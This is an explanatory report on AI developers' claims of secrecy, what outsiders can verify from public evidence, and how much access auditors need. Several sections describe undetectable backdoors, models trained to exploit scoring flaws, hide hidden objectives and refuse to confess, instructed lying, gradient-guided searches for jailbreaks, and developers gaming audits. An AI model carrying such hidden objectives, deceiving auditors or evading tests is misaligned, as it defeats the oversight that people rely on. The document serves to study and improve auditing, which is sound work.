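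Apple sued OpenAI and two of its own former employees in July 2026, alleging that they had misused Apple's secrets to develop consumer devices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI countersued in November, alleging that Apple had obtained confidential plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. Both companies deny wrongdoing. The dispute concerns hardware, not AI models, but it illustrates how much knowledge can move with staff. OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple to join it.

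### Reasons to doubt a claim of secrecy

The same movement of staff weakens some claims of secrecy, because a rival that has hired dozens of a developer's engineers may already know much of what the developer is protecting. The developer cannot be sure what its rivals know, and if secrecy is convenient, it has little reason to find out. An auditor that works with several developers could tell when a supposed secret is common practice, but it would have to avoid leaking one client's methods to another.

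Some valuable methods are already public. Bucknall and colleagues cite FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the main calculations in a language model, as the kind of advance a developer might want to hide. Its inventors, who claimed a speedup of up to 7.6 times, published the method in 2022, so developers throughout the industry could adopt it.

Secrets also lose value as competitors improve. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate of algorithmic progress that implies a method twice as efficient as everyone else's will be ordinary after about eight months. A developer would therefore lose much less by publishing it after a year than by publishing it immediately, so the reasons for keeping a new method secret do not justify keeping it secret forever.

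Developers also withhold information because it would embarrass them or help someone sue them. A report on a failed safety test might also describe an original testing method that competitors would like to copy. The developer could then call the whole report confidential, even though it could disclose the failure without describing the method.

Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models' weights, provide the most direct evidence that disclosure need not ruin a company. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published the weights of major models and stayed in business. Alibaba can earn money by selling the computing power to run them. OpenAI released the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, in 2025, yet the American advisory lists it among the models that Moonshot distilled.

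This evidence has limits. A company trying to catch up may gain customers and attention by giving its models away, but the leader would give up its main advantage. All six companies in the American advisory have published the weights of at least some models. If the agencies are right about distillation, developers that kept their own weights secret paid for part of the research that supports those models. The success of open-weight companies would then show that some developers can survive disclosure, but not that all could.

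Most developers that release their models' weights still withhold the training data. One possible reason is that the data remains commercially useful for training their next model. Another is that publishing it would make it easier for copyright holders to sue. Outsiders cannot tell which reason matters more. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so publication is at least possible, but as a non-profit research organisation it has less to lose commercially.

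### Do disclosure duties reduce innovation?

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) studied an American law that made most patent applications public about two years earlier. It compared American patents with unaffected European patents on the same inventions. After the law took effect, later inventors cited the American patents sooner and more often, and there were signs that companies duplicated less of each other's research. Earlier disclosure seems to have helped inventors build on existing work.

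European rules require some companies to publish their financial statements, depending on their size. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) found that forced publication discouraged innovation and concentrated it among a few large companies. Benefits to competitors and customers did not seem to make up for the loss.

Arrow's argument may explain part of the difference. Inventors who disclose through a patent can still stop others from using the invention, while a company that publishes its accounts gets no protection in return. A law that forced AI developers to publish their methods would be more like the accounting rules. Neither study concerned AI or tested confidential disclosure to an auditor.

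Drug companies offer a closer comparison for safety results. A 2007 American law requires them to post summary results of many clinical trials on a public website, but not to publish their manufacturing processes. Competitors can still learn from the results and might, for instance, abandon a similar drug after a rival's trial fails. But patients and doctors get the information they need to judge a treatment without learning exactly how to make it.

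### A test for secrecy claims

A claim of secrecy is easier to judge if you consider one piece of information at a time and ask three questions about it:

- What could a rival do with the information that it cannot do now?
- Would telling only an auditor cause the same harm?
- Does anyone need the information to judge whether the system is safe?

Because the developer knows its own business best, it should have to explain specifically how a rival could use the information, not just say that the information is sensitive. If a rival would gain little, the developer has no strong commercial reason to withhold the information from the public. If a rival would gain a lot and the information matters to safety, an auditor should see it in confidence. Information that would help a rival and has no bearing on safety can stay secret.

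Developers have the strongest case for secrecy over a model's weights, unless they have already published them. A rival with a copy could run the model immediately, and a criminal could remove its safeguards. Giving an auditor a copy would be almost as dangerous if the auditor's computers were insecure. But the auditor could instead test the weights on the developer's own machines, and these tests can find dangerous behaviour that ordinary questions miss. The developer should therefore keep the weights from the public but let an auditor test them.

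A rival would learn little from a list of data sources that named Wikipedia and public web pages, but might learn more from one that disclosed an exclusive licence or the exact proportion of each source. The list matters to safety if it shows, for example, that the training data included detailed work on dangerous viruses or the answers to a safety test. Publishing the broad categories and giving an auditor the full details would protect most of the commercial value. The developer might still object that the list would expose it to copyright claims, but that is a separate concern from losing a trade secret. xAI is already fighting a California law on disclosing training data, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

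The case for secrecy is weakest for safety test results. Suppose testers obtained usable weapons instructions in three of a thousand attempts. A rival cannot use that number to build a better model. It might learn something about an unreleased model's abilities, which is a reason to delay publication until release. Attackers could use the three successful requests, so the developer should show those only to an auditor. The developer may also fear that a bad result will send customers to a competitor, but the competitor would then gain because customers had learned something true about the product, not because it had copied anything.

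## What can outsiders check from public information alone?

Outsiders without special access can read what a developer publishes and use its products. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. For a few claims, the published material contains all the evidence needed, so keeping everything else secret doesn't make them harder to check.

### A proof that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code and no version for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could have read it all, but outsiders established within a day that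 the proof is correct.

They could do this because the code is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or a secret model wrote the proof, so a checker does not need the model, its weights or its prompts.

The kernel's approval shows that the code proves something, but not that it proves the advertised theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, recommends several tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its public library of mathematics, report how the proof did on four criteria:

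- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
- The proof does not exploit a bug in Lean. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

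One mathematician could repeat much of this alone. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files on servers at the University of Waterloo and confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic, but he published the scripts, so anyone can run them without the tool instead of trusting its report.

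Some results that come with Lean code are harder to check than this. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the main theorem of the paper. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" might assume so.

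### How much did people help?

A correct proof does not show how its authors found it. Torres summarises an article in *Quanta Magazine* that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what AI can do without an expert, but a Lean file contains no evidence of how much guidance the AI received.

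Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The company also said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The manuscripts address 372 of them, or 9.3%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried.

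Outsiders can check each of the 234 solutions but not the 4,000 figure, because OpenAI did not have to publish anything about the failures. The model would be far more reliable than OpenAI claims if the true number were 1,000, and far less reliable if it were 40,000.

"A single prompt" could also mean one attempt or many. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the developer sends the same prompt ten times and keeps any success, the model solves 9.6% of its problems, and every solution still comes from a single prompt. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but outsiders could not rule it out from the published material for most of the results. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had released the prompts for only ten proofs, along with summaries of the model's attempts at those ten problems. Even with every prompt, outsiders could not repeat the work until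 OpenAI released the model.

A dispute in biology raised the same problem. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

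Other laboratories can find out what the enzymes do, but not how closely Anthropic's staff directed the agents. Dated notes could show when the Copenhagen team made its discovery, but only Anthropic has the agents' logs and the records of Claude's training.

### What black-box tests establish

Few claims about AI products come with a proof that a computer can check, such as a Lean file. An outsider who doubts that a model refuses to help with weapons has to test it, usually with black-box access.

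One working recipe refutes the claim. The tester should still record the exact request, the date and the number of attempts, because a model's answers vary and the developer may change the product the next day.

No number of refusals can prove that the behaviour is absent, but they can put a limit on how often it is likely to occur. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 requests at random from those that users really send, and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is *r*, the chance of this result is

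(1 − *r*)<sup>1000</sup>.

That chance is about 5% when *r* is 0.3%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the model fails no more than three times in a thousand. If users send ten million such requests a year, the model could still give 30,000 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to three in ten thousand, the tester would need about 10,000 refusals in a row.

The calculation does not apply when someone is trying to make the model fail. An attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works, so a failure too rare to appear in a random sample may still be easy to find.

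A dishonest developer could also hide a behaviour where testers have almost no chance of finding it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that behaves differently only when its input contains a valid digital signature, a code that nobody can feasibly produce without a secret key. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a tester who can only query the model and lacks the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Ordinary developers have little reason to do this, but a buyer worried about sabotage could not rule it out by querying the model.

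### Benchmarks and secret training data

Developers often support claims about a model's ability with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If the questions and the model are available, an outsider can rerun the test to check the score. The score is harder to interpret when the training data is secret.

As with GPT-4's unicorn, a model may be recalling what it saw in training. Engineers call it contamination when the training data includes a benchmark's questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model can solve 60% of those it has never seen. If it has memorised the answers to 200 of them, it gets those 200 right and solves 480 of the other 800, for a score of 68%. A model that can solve 68% without having memorised any answers gets the same score. An outsider who cannot search the training data has to look for indirect evidence of contamination.

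Outsiders can test a benchmark score by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for a well-known set of school arithmetic problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The accuracy of some models fell by as much as 8%, while many of the leading models showed little sign of a drop. The comparison is fair only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, which the researchers had to check separately.

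*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) describes a cleverer test. The questions in a benchmark file are often in an arbitrary order, and a model that was not trained on the file should be no more likely to favor that order than any other. A tester can therefore compare the probability the model assigns to the published order with the probabilities it assigns to 99 random shuffles. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order will rank first only about once in a hundred times, so a first-place ranking is good evidence of contamination.

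The test needs the model's probabilities, which many developers hide, partly because outsiders have used them to recover secret weights. It also misses some contamination, since a developer that shuffled the questions before training, or trained on reworded versions, could pass.

The owner of a benchmark can make contamination less likely by keeping the questions secret, but readers then have to trust the owner's account of what the questions measure. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer receives the questions during the test and could train its next model on them.

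### Choosing which scores to report

Even a clean benchmark can mislead if the developer publishes only its best results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

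Luck affects every score, so the best of many scores is usually too high. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (the standard deviation). On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real, and retesting only the winner would show how much.

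Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the site's contests, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A company with more of this data can train its models to give answers that voters like. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. But nobody disputed that private testing took place, and readers could not have known from the public rankings how many versions a company had tried.

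The version of a model that scores best may not be the one the developer releases. In April 2025 LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, said Meta should have made clearer that the Llama 4 model near the top of its rankings had been customised to appeal to voters. Meta had released a different version.

### Is the service running the advertised model?

Customers usually run a model over the internet, on a provider's computers. The provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or storing the weights less precisely. The customer sees only the answers, and the same model may answer the same question differently each time, so one odd answer doesn't prove that the provider has done either.

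An outsider who has a genuine copy of a model can use statistics to help check whether a service is running the same model. Suppose you ask both the copy and the service to name a colour, 100 times each. The copy answers "blue" 60 times and the service 40 times. If they were the same model, a gap that large would occur about once in 200 such tests.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) generalized this test in *Model Equality Testing* by comparing whole answers instead of counting one word. If two sets of answers come from the same model, answers in one set should resemble those in the other about as much as they resemble each other. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 online services offering four of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

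A difference does not prove fraud, since the provider may have used different settings or made a mistake. Customers may not mind a slightly less precise copy if it is cheaper, but they can reasonably expect the provider to tell them they are getting one.

A dishonest provider can also make the substitution much harder to detect. If it sends only a tenth of requests to the cheaper model, the 20-point gap in the colour test shrinks to two points, and the tester needs about a hundred times as many answers to find it. A provider that recognised the tester's account could send all the tester's requests to the genuine model.

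The public has no genuine copy of closed models such as GPT-6. Outsiders can detect a change by comparing today's answers with last month's, but they cannot tell whether the service ever matched the model that the developer described in its safety report. Checking that requires the developer's help, perhaps through a cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer.

### How much do developers publish?

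If outsiders cannot learn something by using a product, they depend on what the developer chooses to publish. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere measure how much developers disclose in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers the large general-purpose models that other products build on. For the first edition, in October 2023, they asked 100 questions about each of ten developers, such as whether it disclosed the wages of the workers who labelled its data. The average score was 37 out of 100, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues. It rose to 58 in 2024.

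*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, reports that the average score fell to 40. It covers 13 companies, seven of which submitted reports on their own models. The index team prepared the other six reports, including those on Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored highest, and Stanford University (2025) describes three groups of companies, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15.

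The fall from 58 to 40 reflects changes in the index as well as in companies' behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* acknowledges that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original questions. That edition also added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The added companies cannot explain the drop in Meta's own score from 60 to 31, but the new questions might explain part of it.

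In 2025, developers published least about the data and computing power used in training and about how people use the models after release. Customers can learn almost nothing about these from the product, so outsiders have to rely on what developers publish.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on questions about how they built their models. Business customers may ask more questions than the public does, and switch suppliers if they get no answer. These four companies may also lose less by disclosing their methods, if those methods are less valuable to competitors. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

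A high score also does not mean that a company's statements are true. If a developer publishes the amount of computing power it used, outsiders still cannot check the figure without the developer's records. But once the figure is public, an auditor, a court or a former employee could later contradict it.

### Trusting an agency instead of the evidence

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods. A full account would have let any cryptographer check the claim, but might also have helped attackers target systems that rely on those algorithms.

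The public did have some evidence from people outside the companies. On 2 December three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but that there was no immediate threat, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The companies' statement then confirmed that the American announcement had referred to their work.

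Whitehouse's confirmation is better evidence than the companies' word. His agency employs experts in cryptography, does not sell AI models, and would damage its reputation by endorsing a false claim. But it learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and it has not said whether it checked the mathematics itself or relied on American analysis. If it relied on American analysis, the two governments' statements amount to only one check.

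The agency also wants organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, so it has some reason to emphasise the discovery. Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that the agency's deadlines were not optional, but he also played down the danger and left the deadlines unchanged.

Much of the claim remains unconfirmed in public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the American government has explained whether the weaknesses break any algorithm or only make it somewhat less secure than experts believed. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the two companies found the same weakness. The companies say they reported their findings "promptly", but readers cannot check this because the companies are withholding the exact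 dates of discovery.

Withholding the evidence also had a downside. CyberScoop describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply as investors tried to make sense of the warnings.

Anthropic had announced a different cryptographic result on 30 November, a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum standards. It published the papers, and within days independent cryptographers concluded that the attack was not practical. Only outsiders whom the companies or the American government had chosen to tell could give a second opinion on the withheld discoveries.

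## How much access does an auditor need?

A developer that won't publish its evidence may still show it to an auditor, and the two then have to agree on how much the auditor will see. The auditor may miss a serious fault if it sees too little, but access beyond what the claim requires adds to the developer's risk without improving the audit.

### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict using sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator (their word for an auditor), and let *R*<sub>E</sub> be the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets have anything in common:

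*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅.

The evaluator also has information (*P*<sub>E</sub>) that it wants to keep from the owner, and the owner may require information (*R*<sub>M</sub>) from the evaluator. If those sets overlap too, the parties have a mutual privacy problem. Bucknall and colleagues use "information" broadly to include access to a model or dataset, and assurances such as evidence that the auditor's computers are secure.

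In the weapons example, an auditor might want access to the model's internals to guide its search for a wording that works, while the developer wants to keep them secret. Both sides have secrets to protect if the auditor's test questions are also secret and the developer insists on watching the tests to prevent misuse of a version of the model without safeguards. The developer will then see the questions, even if it has no interest in them.

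Auditors keep their questions secret mainly to prevent contamination, which inflates a model's score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the effect on four base models, which have had only the first stage of training. After answering one problem from a well-known programming test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four with their official solutions. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of the test. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place to last. That probably overstates the effect, since the model might have solved some leaked questions unaided. The benchmarks were also public, so the result is not evidence that developers take questions from audits.

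Some test questions are too dangerous to share. A test of a model's knowledge of cyberattacks, for example, may contain details useful to attackers. Auditors may also want to hide how they score the answers. If a developer knows that an auditor will judge a filter only by the share of dangerous requests it blocks, the developer can make the filter block almost everything, including harmless requests.

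Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal. Some of the company's cars had software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the computers that run the model.

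Most auditors reach a closed model through the developer's own service. This gives the developer the auditor's test questions in plain text (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). The developer can promise not to store them, but the auditor has to trust it. When OpenAI's o3 model took a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, the test's owners used a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. An auditor could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading closed model's weights for this purpose.

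Keeping the auditor's methods secret also has drawbacks. Readers have to take the quality of the test on trust, and the developer cannot help improve it. After one early outside evaluation, Anthropic staff said that if they had known more about the method, they could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues accept that collaboration can improve a test but warn that it can also make the auditor less independent. They suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for auditors whose tests stay secret.

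When Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025, outside evaluations were voluntary, so a developer that disliked an auditor's terms could refuse the audit. They warn that a badly drafted law could shift the advantage to auditors and force developers to accept insecure audits. The two sides can also resolve a conflict if the auditor can do without the secret, which depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

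### The case against black-box audits

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took the opposite view in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs matter, and the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited.

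White-box access lets a tester calculate some of what they would otherwise have to guess. The tester can use the model's gradients to find small changes to a failed request that would make a dangerous answer more likely, and repeat the calculation until the model gives one. The input that works may look like nonsense that no human tester would have tried.

Casper and colleagues describe two other uses of white-box access:

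- **Fine-tuning** means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Safety training can suppress a dangerous ability without removing it, and a small number of harmful examples may be enough to bring it back. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can find out whether the ability is still there.
- **Interpretability** can provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose the developer claims that the model does not tailor its answers to a user's politics. Queries can only provide examples in which it did not. If the auditor cannot tell from the model's activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence, because the model has apparently not kept the information it would need.

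They also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data, code and the results of the developer's own tests. This information can guide the auditor's tests. For example, if an auditor learns that the people who rated the model's answers all came from one country, it knows which biases to look for.

The paper is a survey and an argument, not an experiment. Some of its authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models and would benefit from deeper access. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect. They also note that some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had no access to those models' internals. These researchers developed the attacks on open-weight models, then found that they also worked on the closed ones.

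Cen and Alur (2024) make a better case for queries in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They argue that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, that it carries less risk than deeper access, and that it suits AI systems because an auditor can easily query them repeatedly. The results also reflect how the system would behave in practice. But they do not claim that queries are always enough, and they ask when an auditor needs more, which has to be answered by experiment.

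### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers have tested auditors' methods by planting a fault in a model and challenging people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts the team that failed, which could only query the model, with a successful team that had the weights and training data.

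This auditing game, often cited as evidence for white-box access, included only one team that had to rely on queries, and that team may have failed for reasons other than its limited access. The game also cannot show whether access to the weights or to the training data mattered more. This matters for bargaining because a developer might be willing to share one but not the other.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeats the exercise on a much larger scale. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

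With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the target's activations helped with some models but made the agent less successful with those most thoroughly trained against confessing. In one case, reading the activations raised the number of runs in which the agent detected a bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8 out of 16, and the best black-box tool raised it to 15.

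Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence and failed to use it, or followed a false lead from a tool. Skilled people might get more out of white-box tools than this agent did. The researchers also planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training. On the models hardest to audit, no tool of either kind beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

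The value of white-box tools also varies with the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases. All three white-box tools helped an auditing agent uncover racial bias, but one made the agent worse at uncovering age bias.

These results weaken the claim that an auditor with more access will always find more, but they do not show that ordinary customers' access is enough. The best tool in *AuditBench* works by sending a model raw text, which a service that puts every request into a chat format would block. A developer could let an auditor send raw text without revealing any weights.

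### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues point out that an auditor also needs data and computing power, which the debate about access neglects. An auditor that cannot see a model's internals might make up for it by sending more queries or analysing the answers more thoroughly. In November 2026 they published experiments that varied access, data and computing power together.

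They trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do the auditor's job. Three things determined what the probe could do:

- **Access** was the information it received about each answer. At the lowest level it saw only the model's output. The next level added the model's numerical scores, and further levels added its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.
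- **Data** was the number of queries.
- **Computing power** was the size of the probe.

The researchers trained probes with every combination of these resources and recorded how well each did. If two combinations do equally well, an auditor can use either. A curve drawn through all the combinations that give the same result shows how much more of one resource an auditor needs to make up for having less of another.

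#### Measuring unfairness

The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and measured how far, on average, the probe's estimate was from the true gap.

More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs and an auditor with enough outputs already has everything it needs.

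Ordinary statistics leads to the same conclusion about the lender. If an auditor tests the model on 50 randomly chosen men and 50 randomly chosen women, its estimate of the gap will typically be off by about ten percentage points through chance alone, as much as the gap itself. With 5,000 of each, the typical error falls to one point. The auditor does not need to know anything about how the model works.

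#### Detecting manipulated answers

The second task was to catch a developer that cheats. Suppose the lender's model would reject an applicant. When the auditor asks about her, the developer secretly submits a similar applicant whom the model accepts, and reports that result. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small models and tested whether the probe could distinguish honest answers from manipulated ones.

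They scored the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The probe gives each answer a score for how suspicious it is, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three manipulated answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The manipulated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that guesses at random gets 0.5.

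A probe given only the model's predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. An "accept" alone can't be traced to a particular applicant. Access to the model's numerical score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the applicant that later layers discard.

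Even with all of these, the average was only about 0.69, so the probe would rank nearly a third of pairs in the wrong order. Adding queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only if the probe had access to more than the predictions.

This result also limits the first one. An auditor can measure fairness accurately with queries alone if the answers are genuine, but the auditor in this experiment could not check that with queries alone.

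#### Detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each model had labelled simple statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

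Here an auditor could trade data for access, up to a point. The average results were:

| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Having 30 times as many transcripts almost made up for not having access to a hidden layer, but the best result required both the access and the extra transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

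The averages conceal large differences between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access raised the score by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. A rule about access based on tests of Gemma could therefore leave auditors of Mistral's model with much less access than they need.

A more serious problem was that the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model falsely telling a user with harmful intentions that it did not know the answer to a question. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the new ones. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance.

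More access and data sometimes made the probes perform worse, perhaps because they had learned features specific to one kind of lie. An auditor who wants to catch unfamiliar kinds of lies may therefore gain more from varied examples than from access to more layers of the model.

A high AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is if lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and one reply in a hundred is a lie. Among 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so only about 15% of the flagged replies would be lies. An auditor could use such a detector to choose which conversations to read, but not to prove that a particular reply was a lie.

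#### How far the results go

The models in the first two tasks were tiny, each taking only five numbers as input, and the researchers had generated the data themselves. The third task used real language models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they were open-weight, and the lies came from a benchmark.

Goyal and colleagues also point out that a better probe might do more with the same resources. Their results show what an auditor can achieve with a certain level of access, but not that the auditor needs that much.

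The experiments do not settle the argument with Casper and colleagues either. The probes could read hidden layers, but they could not use gradients to search for dangerous inputs, fine-tune the model or inspect its training data. Returns from white-box access diminished quickly when it was used to read activations and judge answers the model had already given, but they may diminish much more slowly for an auditor looking for a wording that defeats a safeguard.

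### Which secrets can an auditor do without?

An auditor and a developer can use these findings to negotiate access one claim at a time. The table applies the findings to some typical claims. It draws on Casper and colleagues for the uses of access that Goyal and colleagues did not test.

| Claim | What the auditor needs most | What the developer can probably keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| "The model treats men and women alike." | Thousands of queries | Weights, activations and training methods |
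| "These answers really came from our model." | Scores and hidden layers, or some independent proof | Training data |
| "The model did not lie in these conversations." | One hidden layer, and examples of many kinds of lie | The deeper layers, for most models |
| "No rewording will get weapons instructions out of the model." | A search guided by gradients | Training data and most training methods |
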